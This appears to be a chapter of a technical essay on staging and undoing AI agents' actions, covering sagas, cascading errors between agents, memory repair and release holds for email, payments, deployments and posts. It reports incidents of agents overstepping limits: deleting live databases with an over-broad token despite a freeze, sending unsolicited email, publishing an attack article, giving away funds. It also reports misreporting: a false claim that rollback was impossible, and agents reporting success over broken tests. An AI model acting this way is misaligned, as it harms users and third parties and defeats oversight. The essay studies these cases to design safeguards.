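In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), language models first draw up a plan, such as the flights, trains and hotels for a trip, and the user approves it. The system then turns each booking into a saga step with its own compensation and records which bookings depend on one another. After a failure, it can cancel the affected bookings and replan only that part of the trip.

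STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, can undo its actions while a repair is still under way. According to Kang and colleagues, it divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them. STRATUS keeps or undoes each transaction based on a numerical score for the severity of the fault.

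| System | Who supplies the undo step | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical saga | The programmer | A crash, or a command from the program |
| SagaLLM | A language model, before the job starts | A failed step, or an objection from a checking agent |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's supplier or a language model | A tool error that RAC can't otherwise resolve, or an error found by a developer's prompt |
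| STRATUS | An undo agent, from its stack of actions | The severity score |

SagaLLM's checking agents could in principle catch a wrong decision even when every tool works. In Chang and Geng's dinner-planning task, Claude 3.7 responded to a flight delay by having the host leave home with a turkey in the oven, although the instructions required someone to stay. SagaLLM has separate agents check such constraints, and each reads only a short text so that it doesn't lose track of them. At the shop, such an agent would still need the payment company's records to recognize the test charges.

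A checking agent's false alarm also does more harm when the actions are real. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the task with the permanent machine failure, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but an AI travel agent that did the same with real bookings would send airlines and hotels thousands of pointless cancellations.

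STRATUS's score avoids that kind of open-ended judgment, but it works only if a wrong action worsens something measurable, such as a cloud service's error rate or response time. If the shop's checkout began rejecting more orders after the fix, a score could detect that, but it would miss the wrong refunds because every server would still be running normally.

Chang and Geng promise either a completed job or a compensated return to the original state. Their travel example falls short because cancelling a flight can incur a fee. More generally, *Always-On Agents* found that researchers often propose recovery mechanisms for agents but almost never measure how well they work, and that the field has no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent.

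### When to act first and when to hold

The best argument for acting first is the original argument for sagas, which is that a job holding seats, stock or data until its outcome is certain makes everyone else wait. An agent that acts first also learns right away if a hotel is full and can choose another. If cancelling is free and quick, a wrong booking does little harm.

The argument for holding an effect is that compensating for it later depends on other people. A customer has to return the money, and a reader has to see the correction and believe it. Tests of Atomix showed that holding clearly works better than compensation for emails.

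The model of the hold can be reduced to a quick test. Let R be the cost of repairing a wrong action, including its residue, and q the share of errors that a hold of h hours would catch. With p and c as before (the chance of an error and the hourly cost of delay), acting first is cheaper when:

pqR < ch

Suppose 5% of an agent's hotel bookings are wrong, and holding each one for an hour would catch 80% of the errors but cost 50 cents per booking because rooms may sell out. If cancelling a wrong booking takes 3 euros' worth of work, the hold saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.12 euros per booking on average, so the agent should book at once. If the booking is non-refundable and costs 300 euros, the hold saves 12 euros, so the agent should wait.

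R also depends on when somebody finds the error. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday costs nothing to cancel on Thursday but may cost the full price on Saturday. Acting first therefore suits effects whose errors people usually find in time to cancel. It also requires someone to keep checking for errors after the release, because nobody will run a compensation for an error they don't know about.

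Only one of these studies directly compares blocking with compensation, and its results are inconclusive. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse, against a simple version of saga-style compensation. Blocking scored higher in 12 of 18 combinations of model and company, but often by less than the margin of error. At all three companies, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two strongest models, scored best with neither method. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show which method prevented more harm.

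Many jobs call for releasing some effects at once and holding others. The shop can deploy its tested checkout fix immediately and hold the emails. The refunds are harder to reverse than they seem. Sending one takes a single request to Stripe, but getting the money back may take 55 separate conversations.

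## When other agents have already acted on the error

The shop's refund job had one agent, so everything that went wrong could be traced to one list. If several agents share the work, others may use the list before anyone questions it. One agent might write emails from it, and another might save "200 customers affected" to a memory that all the shop's agents read. Asking 55 customers to return the money would not correct the emails or the shared memory.

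In classical systems, crashes create orphan messages. Among agents, a message, file or memory also becomes an orphan when somebody withdraws the result it was based on. Withdrawing one agent's work can then force another to redo its own, much like the domino effect in classical systems.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes a job in which one branch reserves a room and another sends invitations that name it. The job then drops the first branch and cancels the reservation. The agent that sent the invitations did its work correctly, but the guests now have invitations to a room that is no longer booked.

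### Waiting for a result or working ahead

Databases have the same problem. *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) describes a transaction that changes x from 1 to 2. A second transaction reads the 2 and sets y to 3. The first then aborts, so the database restores x to 1. This causes a cascading abort, in which the database must also abort the second transaction because it used a value that has been undone.

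If the second transaction has already committed, the database has promised that its result is permanent. Keeping the result means relying on a withdrawn value, and undoing it breaks the promise. Two rules prevent this situation. If transaction i reads something that transaction j wrote, with r for the time of the read and c for the time of a commit, they are:

- **Recoverable:** cⱼ < cᵢ. A transaction may use unfinished work but can't commit until that work has committed.
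- **Avoiding cascading aborts:** cⱼ < rᵢ. A transaction can't even read the work until it has committed.

When these rules are applied to agents, "verified" replaces "committed". Under the recoverable rule, the shop's writing agent may start from an unverified list, but its emails can't be sent until the list passes its check. Under the stricter rule, the agent can't start until the list passes.

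Databases usually follow the stricter rule because the looser one requires a lot of bookkeeping to track which transactions have read what, and one abort could force any number of others to abort. The wait is short when a transaction lasts milliseconds, but an agent's task can last minutes or hours.

### Tracking who used what

Under the recoverable rule, the shop has to know what each effect depends on. Ordinary software outside the agents can track this:

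1. **Identify every result.** Give each message, file, memory record and tool reply an identifier and a version number.
2. **Record every read.** Note each result that an agent receives.
3. **Link every write.** When an agent produces something, link it to everything the agent has read so far.
4. **Mark its status.** A new result is unverified until a check accepts or rejects it.
5. **Trace backwards before release.** Follow the links from a staged effect through all the agents involved, and release it only if every result on the way is verified.
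6. **Trace forwards after a rejection.** Pause the agents that read the rejected result, withdraw what they made from it and cancel their staged effects. List any effects that have already left, so that someone can compensate for them.

If D(o) contains the effect o itself and everything it depends on, directly or through other agents, the rule in step 5 is:

Release(o) ⇒ Verified(d) for every d in D(o)

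A check of the last agent's work is not enough, because an email can faithfully repeat a wrong list.

*Always-On Agents* points out that a system can't use these links for a rollback unless it records them when the agent acts. Wang, Wen and colleagues add that agent frameworks often keep no record of which effects have left, so the list in step 6 would have gaps. Messages between agents need tracking too. Bernstein and colleagues' model allows transactions to send each other messages only through the database, because otherwise the database couldn't control how they affect one another. Similarly, if agents communicate over an untracked channel, the record would lack the links those messages create.

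### A job with three agents

Suppose the shop gives its next refund job to three agents. A planner decides what counts as a double charge, a researcher uses the plan to list the customers, and a writer prepares emails from the list. The researcher and the writer each need ten minutes, and the shop starts checking each result as soon as it is ready:

| Agent | Finishes at minute | Check takes | Check ends at minute |
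|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Researcher | 10 | 40 minutes | 50 |
| Writer | 20 | 10 minutes | 30 |

The emails depend on all three results, so they can leave at minute max(5, 50, 30) = 50. Other rules give different times:

| Rule | Emails leave at minute | Not yet verified |
|---|---|---|
| Send the emails when they are written | 20 | The list and the emails |
| Wait for the check of the emails | 30 | The list |
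| Wait for every check | 50 | Nothing |
| Start each agent only after its input has passed | 75 | Nothing |

If the list contains test charges again, the shop finds out at minute 50. By then, customers would have had the wrong emails for 30 minutes under the loosest rule. Under the next rule, they would have had them for 20 minutes, even though the emails had passed their own check.

The strictest rule delays the emails by 25 minutes in every job. In return, the writer never works from a list that later fails, but that saves little here. If the list fails once and the second version passes, the emails leave at minute 100 when the writer works ahead and at minute 125 when it waits. Working ahead wastes ten minutes of the writer's effort in that case, but it is faster whether or not the list fails, as long as everything the writer produces stays staged.

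The slowest check sets the release time. Cutting the researcher's check from 40 minutes to 20 would let the emails leave at minute 30, but checking the emails themselves faster would not release them any sooner.

More agents also mean more chances of an error. If five agents are each independently wrong 2% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With 20 agents it is 33%. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance of at least one error but makes it more likely that several agents are wrong together.

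*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets later agents use a result while its check is still running. If the check changes the result substantially, the system goes back to the last verified output and reruns the affected steps. This took up to 48.7% less time than waiting for each check. Compared with using no checks, the system raised accuracy by 18.3% on average.

Working ahead is worthwhile because checks often change nothing. On coding, maths and instruction-following tasks, the checked output commonly matched the original more than 60% of the time. But on tool-use tasks, some checks left only 10 to 13% of outputs unchanged, so much of the work done ahead could be wasted. "Substantially" is also a risky standard for payments. A refund list with one wrong name removed looks almost the same as before, so the shop should treat any change to the list as a failure.

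Ro and colleagues also planted errors in more than 100 workflows to see which steps most needed a check. Errors in the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by errors in the first. Errors in the middle did the least, because later agents often corrected them. But the study measured only the final answer. If an agent in the middle sends a mistaken email or refund, no later agent can correct the harm, so the shop should check any agent that can send them, whatever its position.

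### Systems that limit the spread

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every user, agent and outside source a trust level, and each piece of information starts with its source's level. An agent may act on information at its own level. It may also read less trusted information, but must not act on it until a separate verifier model has approved it. SAFEFLOW also keeps a graph of which tasks depend on which. When a task fails, the system tells the agents whose tasks depend on it to stop, retry or make a new plan.

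Li and colleagues tested ten models on 25 scenarios in which two to five agents competed for shared resources such as documents. Each model solved 0 to 5 scenarios without SAFEFLOW and 15 to 25 with it. The scenarios tested timing conflicts, which SAFEFLOW handles with locks and scheduling, but they didn't measure how far a wrong result spreads.

A test of 332 misleading screens is more relevant. One screen showed a pop-up offering 90% off in exchange for the user's social security number. The models acted unsafely in 56 to 79% of cases without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. Li and colleagues designed both tests themselves, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

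SAFEFLOW can therefore stop a cascade that starts with an untrusted source, but it does less about a mistake by a trusted agent. If the shop's researcher and writer have the same trust level, the writer may act on the wrong list at once, and the dependency graph helps only after somebody has found the error. The published labelling rule also gives new information the trust level of the agent that produced it, so an agent's summary of a doubtful web page could end up more trusted than the page.

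**State footprints** would cover mistakes from any source. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, October 2026) defines a task's footprint as everything the task reads and writes across the agent's own context and files, outside systems, and the orchestrator, the software that hands out tasks. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The orchestrator would detect when conflicting tasks ran in the wrong order, before their effects became public, which would prevent some cascades. If a task still failed, the orchestrator would undo its writes and the tasks that had read them, while unrelated tasks continued.

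Mraz and colleagues haven't built this tracker, but their experiments show why agents need one. In one coding task, several agents removed an outdated option from Django, a framework for building websites. In the failure they describe, one agent deletes a piece of data that a second agent's code still reads. The second agent and a third also edit the same test file, and one overwrites the other's work. Every agent reports success. The overwritten test is the worse fault because the remaining tests still pass.

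Running the agents in parallel, with only the planned order of tasks enforced, took about 40% less time than running them one at a time but produced faulty code. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies. The repaired plan worked with both models they tried and was 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. But the planner found the dependencies only after a failed run, which is acceptable for code in a test folder but not for refunds. In two other tasks, every plan was defective, and running the steps in a different order would not have fixed it.

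**CoAgent** lets agents change live systems at once and repairs the conflicts afterwards. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, fix an order among the agents before they start. The system then works as follows:

1. An agent sees only its own changes and those of agents ranked before it.
2. Before each change, the tool saves what it would need to undo that change.
3. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked one has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part of its work.
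4. If changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in the right one.
5. Emails and payments have no undo, so CoAgent refuses them until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

Notices travel only from earlier agents to later ones, so two agents can't keep overturning each other's work.

In one test, agent A repaired several services running a faulty software version, while agent B prepared a trial copy of one of them. B read the version before A had repaired it, so the copy was faulty too. CoAgent notified B of the repair, and B corrected one setting. That took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when a conventional method made B start again.

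Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each. Without coordination, only 13% of the trials ended correctly. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one after the other, was 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens. Locks were only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns, because the agents kept blocking each other. Making an agent start again after a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens. CoAgent's remaining failures came from agents misjudging whether a notice mattered, which happened in five of the 100 trials.

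CoAgent prevents errors caused by bad timing. It guarantees that the result matches what the agents would have produced working one at a time, but agents working that way can still pass on a wrong list. Once the researcher has committed its list, CoAgent allows the emails and deletes the saved undo data, so it can't undo an error found four hours later. The shop could fix both problems by letting the researcher commit only after the list has passed its check. Atomix, which makes a transaction wait for earlier ones that used the same order, would need a similar addition.

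Mozafari (2026), in *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION*, likewise concludes that giving each agent a fixed version of its inputs is not enough when agents that are still working publish results that others use. The agents' writes and visible actions also need coordination, which Mozafari leaves to future work.

### Cleaning up shared memory

Once an error is in a shared memory, deleting the original entry doesn't remove what agents have derived from it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe dependency-guided repair, which starts after somebody has identified the faulty entry:

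1. It builds a graph of what the agent read, concluded, did and saved.
2. It follows the links forward from the faulty entry.
3. It keeps any affected step that also has support from a source the fault didn't reach.
4. It deletes the faulty entry and sets aside unsupported memories derived from it.
5. It reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

The method cleans up after an error but can't undo effects outside the system. A step that has such an effect can be rerun only if the tool can be reset or the agent can compensate for the effect.

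Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases of shopping, travel and customer support. They counted how often it produced a correct answer, and how often a corrected case failed again when the agent answered the same request from the repaired memory. Multiplying the first figure by the proportion of corrected cases that did not fail again gives the share of all cases that stayed correct:

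| Method | Corrected at first | Of these, failed again | Stayed correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| A language model chooses what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair, rerunning every possible step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |
| Clearing the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |

Dependency-guided repair is best at correcting the current answer, but if agents will use the memory again, the more thorough rerun is worth the extra work. Outdated entries were the hardest to repair permanently, and 78.1% of those cases failed again.

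The test also provides little evidence about derived memories, the main way errors spread between agents. The method examined 143 of them and set none aside, because 141 appeared to have independent support. Its standard for support is lenient. If a travel plan fixes both a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan.

Agents may also keep reading a faulty memory during the repair. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) avoids this by withdrawing everything derived from the faulty entry, then restoring only corrected versions that have passed validation. The shop's agents would lack that information for a while, but they couldn't spread the error further.

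### Why influence through a context is hard to trace

A language model's reply can depend on anything in its context, which is the text available to it when it replies. If the researcher has read 300 documents before it writes the list, nobody can tell from the logs which of them affected the list. A single sentence may have determined what the researcher wrote, and its own explanation may leave that sentence out.

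In database theory, Bernstein and colleagues cautiously assume that each value a transaction writes depends on everything the transaction has already read. Mraz and colleagues suggest a similar approach for agents, recording everything an agent observes through its tools and task inputs. This approach misses few affected outputs but flags far too many unaffected ones. If one of the 300 documents turns out to be wrong, the shop has to recheck everything the researcher has written since reading it, even if the document was irrelevant to that work. After a long session, nearly every output counts as depending on nearly everything the agent has read, so one failed check can hold up all the emails.

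Narrower tracking can miss a real influence. Wang, Yu and colleagues rely on the sources that the agent's software records for each step, and warn that missing links leave errors in place and false links cause good work to be discarded. If no links were recorded, a language model can try to infer them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) does this for agent memories, but the same model both proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes.

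Even recording what an agent reads can be difficult. Lyu and colleagues cite the system S-Bus, which reconstructs each agent's reads from its web traffic. In a test on coding tasks, 74% of the reads didn't appear in that traffic. CoAgent avoids this problem by giving agents only tools that declare what they read and write, so agents can't use an ordinary command line.

Deleting a bad message from an agent's prompt may also not be enough to remove its influence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that copies can remain in the session history and in long-term memory. To save time, the server that runs the model may also keep intermediate calculations based on the message. In 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. This can happen only if the server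 session continues after the rollback, so the shop should restart an affected agent in a new session.

The shop can make tracing easier by giving each agent less to read. If the writer receives only the verified plan, the list and an email template, its emails depend on just those three things. Giving it the researcher's whole conversation as well would make them depend on all 300 documents too.

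### Where tracking stops

A shop can track only what happens within its control. Bernstein and colleagues describe a person who reads a transaction's output on a screen and types something based on it into another transaction. If the first transaction aborts, the second should abort too, but the database can't detect that the two are connected. Their remedy is to hold back output until the transaction commits, but this fails when the transaction needs the person's answer to continue.

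Other organisations can act on an agent's error. Suppose a shop's agent sends a supplier an order based on a wrong sales figure, and the supplier's own agent buys materials for it. The shop's records end with the order, so the shop can't see who at the supplier used the figure. It also has no authority to undo the purchase.

Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services accept a task's identifier, include it in every further request they make for that task, and reverse all the effects linked to it when asked. Designing a protocol that could carry these identifiers between arbitrary companies is still an open research question. A supplier would also have to agree to reverse purchases whenever a customer's agent made a mistake.

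The shop can therefore let its agents work ahead internally but should apply the full release rule to anything that leaves. If it has to ask the supplier a question before the sales figure has passed its check, it should mark the figure as provisional and record who received it. The shop can then send the supplier a correction, though it may not reach anyone the supplier has passed the figure on to.

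## The procedure applied to email, payments, deployments and public posts

Once an effect leaves the shop, the company that handles it largely determines whether the shop can still undo it. Gmail gives a sender a few seconds to cancel an email, and one hosting company keeps deleted data for two days. These windows close whether or not anyone has checked the effect, so the shop needs to know how long they are before it sets its own holds.

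People don't seem to supervise agents most closely where there is the least time to undo an action. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate how independently agents acted, on a scale from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8, sending automatic meeting reminders 7.6, and trading cryptocurrency 7.7. Engineers can usually restore the old code after a deployment, but a sent reminder or a completed trade can't be undone. These are only three groups of actions, picked from the extremes of the ratings, and some of the trades may have been simulations.

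### Email

For most senders, an email can't be recalled once the recipient's mail server has accepted it. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail can't recall a sent message, so its Undo button works by delaying the send for a few seconds while the user can still cancel. The delay is five seconds by default, and users can extend it to 30, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The button may be missing when someone uses the account through another program, so an agent that doesn't work through the Gmail website may have no chance to cancel.

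Thirty seconds is long enough to notice a missing attachment but not to check a refund list. If errors take two hours to surface on average, a 30-second hold catches about 0.4% of them. The hold is also too short for a reviewer, since volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for a single decision with the clearest display.

The shop should therefore hold its emails in its own outbox or schedule them for later delivery, which keeps them as drafts until then. During the hold, software can check every name and amount against the approved list, and a person can read a few messages in full.

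Microsoft lets senders recall email, but mainly within one organisation. Its servers delete the message from the recipient's mailbox, even if the recipient has read it or moved it to another folder. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives a success rate of over 90%, compared with 40 to 50% for the older version, which needed the recipient to have Outlook open. Recall has no time limit, but it doesn't delete copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand, and anyone who has read the message may still act on it.

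Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced email recall between organisations in July, with a rollout planned for August and September. It is off by default, and the receiving organisation has to list the sender's organisation as trusted. A company could arrange this with a regular supplier, but the shop's customers mostly use private mailboxes, so the shop can expect to recall almost nothing.

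A well-documented email incident happened on 25 December 2025. The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment in which agents work on open-ended goals with their own email accounts. That day's goal was to do random acts of kindness, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike was furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the agent's log:

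1. At 18:37 UTC, the agent reported that it had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and typed it into Gmail.
2. By 18:42, it had typed the subject and six paragraphs of text.
3. At 18:43, it reported that it had sent the email.

The agent carefully checked that the email had been sent, but no step in the process checked whether Pike wanted it. The agent noted that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59 and that Gmail's "Message sent" notice had appeared. Gmail shows its Undo button next to that notice.

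A longer hold alone would probably not have helped, because the objection came from the recipient. Requiring a person's approval before an agent first writes to a stranger would have stopped this email. A check against the stated goal might have let it through, since a thank-you note is arguably an act of kindness.

The operators had reason to add that step earlier. In two weeks that autumn, their agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained errors. The agents had invented most of the addresses, which limited the harm. After Pike's complaint, the operators told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison first thought removing the agents' email accounts would be better, then realised agents with open access to the web could register new ones. Agents can bypass an outbox in the same way unless their environment also blocks other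 routes out.

Once someone has read a mistaken email, the sender can usually repair the mistake only by sending another, which takes up more of the recipient's time. Willison also describes an agent that runs a café and often sends suppliers several messages headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders. The shop should send one correction that states what was wrong and what the customer has to do, if anything.

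### Payments

Card payments can have a built-in hold. The seller first asks the customer's bank to authorize the payment, and the bank reserves the money. The seller collects it later, in a step called capture. Until then, the seller can cancel the authorization, which releases the money without a refund. The seller has to capture the payment before the authorization expires.

This would have helped the shop before its agent started work. If the checkout had authorized each payment when the customer ordered and captured it when the goods shipped, a check in between could have found the second charges. The shop could then have cancelled those authorizations instead of issuing refunds. But both amounts would have stayed reserved until then, which could matter to a customer with little money in the account.

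Refunds have no capture step that the shop can delay, so they have to wait in the outbox. The same applies to instant bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments, which can arrive within seconds and generally can't be recovered without the recipient's cooperation. Software can do the essential checks before release: that the payment is going to the right recipient, the amount is below a limit, and the sender's balance is what the agent believes it to be.

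The agent Lobstar Wilde shows why the balance matters. On 20 February 2026, its developer, Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and the goal of turning this into $1 million. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Another stranger then asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent its entire holding of the new token. Of two cryptocurrency news sites, ForkLog valued the gift at about $250,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for the tokens.

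According to Pash's account in SolanaFloor, the error began when a tool's name exceeded a length limit and the session crashed. The agent's software didn't save its recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its identity files and long-term notes, but it had no record of its wallet balance or where the tokens had come from. This is close to the classical output commit problem, since the agent acted from a restored state that no longer matched the outside world.

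The simplest protection would have been a limit on the value of each transfer, enforced by the software that holds the wallet's key. Checking the balance just before sending would also have revealed the mismatch. The transfer should also have failed a check against the owner's wishes, because giving away the whole holding hardly serves the goal of making $1 million.

A bank may also hold a payment, but only for certain reasons. In the UK, regulation 86 of the *Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally requires the payer's bank to get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. An amendment that took effect on 30 October 2024, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), allows a longer delay when the bank suspects fraud. For a payment order that the bank receives on a Monday, with no public holidays that week, the deadlines are:

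- **By the end of Tuesday**, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs to know, unless telling the payer would be unlawful.
- **By the end of Friday**, the fourth business day after the order, the delay must end. It must end sooner if the bank has finished its enquiries.

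Unlike most company holds, this one gives the bank time to make a specific check by contacting the payer or someone else who can help, and it can't continue without that check.

The rule won't protect the shop from its own agent's honest mistakes. A wrong refund involves no fraud, so the bank has no grounds for the longer delay. If a criminal tricked the agent into paying, the rule might apply, but the bank would have to become suspicious before the money left. The deadlines start only when the bank receives the order, so the shop can first hold a payment in its own outbox without affecting them.

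Payment records help to establish what happened, but they don't return the money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information presented to each participant in a purchase. These records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they don't help a buyer whose agent has bought something without approval. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls legal protection in such cases "murky". A company that lets an agent pay should therefore assume that getting money back depends on the recipient's goodwill, and set spending limits accordingly.

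### Deployments

The effects of a deployment become irreversible at different times. The shop can usually put old code back within minutes, but it loses an order as soon as a customer gives up, and it loses data when the last usable copy is gone. Companies therefore stage the code and the data differently.

For code, they commonly use a gradual rollout. They send a small share of customers to the new version, watch it for a while, and then increase the share. How much this reveals depends on the number of customers who pass through. Suppose the shop takes 400 orders an hour and sends a tenth of them to its new checkout for 15 minutes, which makes 10 orders:

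| Fault in the new checkout | Chance that at least one of 10 orders fails | Chance that at least one of 100 orders fails |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all orders fail | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| One order in 50 fails | 18% | 87% |

The last column shows what the shop would see if it sent everyone to the new version for the same 15 minutes. A small first stage is therefore good at catching a badly broken checkout, and it loses about five orders instead of 50. A rarer fault will probably show up only after the full release, so the shop has to keep watching. Someone also has to read the rejected orders, because the software that wrongly rejected an order will record it as a correct rejection.

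Data written by new code can remain after the code is rolled back. Suppose the new checkout marks some orders as "duplicate", and the warehouse's software skips every order with that mark. If the shop restores the old checkout, the marks remain and the warehouse continues to skip those orders. It is safer to add the new field without changing the old ones, then switch the code, and wait until the observation period ends before deleting anything the old code needs. The shop can run either version until that deletion, but it still needs a way to find and correct whatever the new version wrote.

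Delayed deletion protects data in a similar way. The hosting company hides deleted data but keeps it for a fixed time, so the customer can ask for it back. An incident in April 2026 showed why it is important to apply the delay to every way of deleting data. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the attached backups with a single request to the hosting company Railway, causing a 30-hour outage. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

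*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's own account of the deletion. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion request sent directly by software took effect at once.

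Railway had already explained this difference earlier that month, when another customer asked for help after losing a database. An employee replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to the website. Under the classes used earlier, the same deletion was restorable if made through the website and apparently irreversible if made by the other route.

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the restoration appeared complete. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours, however the deletion is requested, and also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

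The delay would have made the outage quick to repair, but keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion. Railway already had a way to stage changes so that nothing takes effect until a user sees the differences and presses a button, but the agent bypassed it. Two days is ample for a database that a business uses all day, because someone will notice it is gone within minutes, but far too short for an archive that staff open once a year.

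In the better-known case, from July 2025, an agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but the freeze was evidently only a request and didn't block the agent's commands. Removing the agent's write access to the live database would have stopped the deletion.

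The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly, a software engineer. Replit's guide, quoted in The Stack, said that a rollback would restore database changes but discard everything done since the checkpoint, including people's edits and the agent's conversation. An engineer should therefore consult the provider's documentation, rather than the agent, about undoing an action, and save the logs before undoing it.

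A confirmation question is a weak substitute for staging because it may never reach anyone. Yao and colleagues describe a database tool in the official MCP registry that asks the user before deleting a whole database, but goes ahead if the user's application can't display the question. Several popular applications can't display it and don't ask their own. But when they ran Codex with nobody present, it refused the deletion because no one could approve it. The shop's release service should likewise treat silence as a refusal.

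### Public posts and published packages

A public post becomes irreversible when the first outsider reads or copies it. This can happen within seconds if the website automatically emails subscribers or passes new posts to other sites. Most publishing software can keep a post as a private draft and publish it at a set time, so staging is easy. The draft needs to actually be private, since some websites show an unpublished page to anyone who guesses its address.

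During the hold, software can compare every figure in the post with its source. A person should decide whether to publish anything about a named individual, because the harm it could do is hard to measure and harder to undo. The shop can usually wait overnight to publish, but a count such as "200 customers" may have changed by then.

An AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 shows the danger of letting agents post publicly. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a person who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, built with OpenClaw, submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then wrote and published an angry article about him. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit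 Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's first account.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own, although he couldn't tell whether its operator had ordered the attack. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They didn't explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, according to the copy of Shambaugh's account in Longterm Wiki.

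The article would not have gone out if drafts expired unless a person approved them and separate software held the website password. A timed hold would not have stopped it if the article had been published automatically when the hold ended. If the operator did order the attack, no approval step under their control would have helped.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reported that the agent later published an apology. An author can do little more to repair a post than publish a correction in the same place and send requests to anyone who has copied the original. The author quickly loses control of the copies. For example, Shambaugh's account of the operator's explanation also appears in AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026), so editing his own website would not change every version people read.

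Publishing a software package is like publishing a post, except that other people's computers run it. A registry can remove a bad version, but not from machines that have already installed it. The publisher can stage a release by first installing it on test machines the way an outside user would. Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. Three days, the default in GitHub's Dependabot, is long enough to avoid most malicious versions of popular packages. That wait would also have protected all 15 systems that ran the package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI.

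Waiting periods also delay fixes. If a publisher notices after a week that a release damages data, users with a three-day wait have already installed it and will wait another three days for the corrected version. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, so a publisher whose mistake is a security flaw should report it as one. For other mistakes, the publisher should also tell users directly.

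### The shop's release policy

The shop can now write down what its agent may release and when. Four rules apply to everything in the outbox:

- Only the release service has the credentials for payments, email, deployment and publishing.
- A staged effect expires if it needs approval and nobody gives it.
- The countdown for a hold pauses while the people who are supposed to check are away.
- Requests to customers for repayment follow the same rules as the original refunds.

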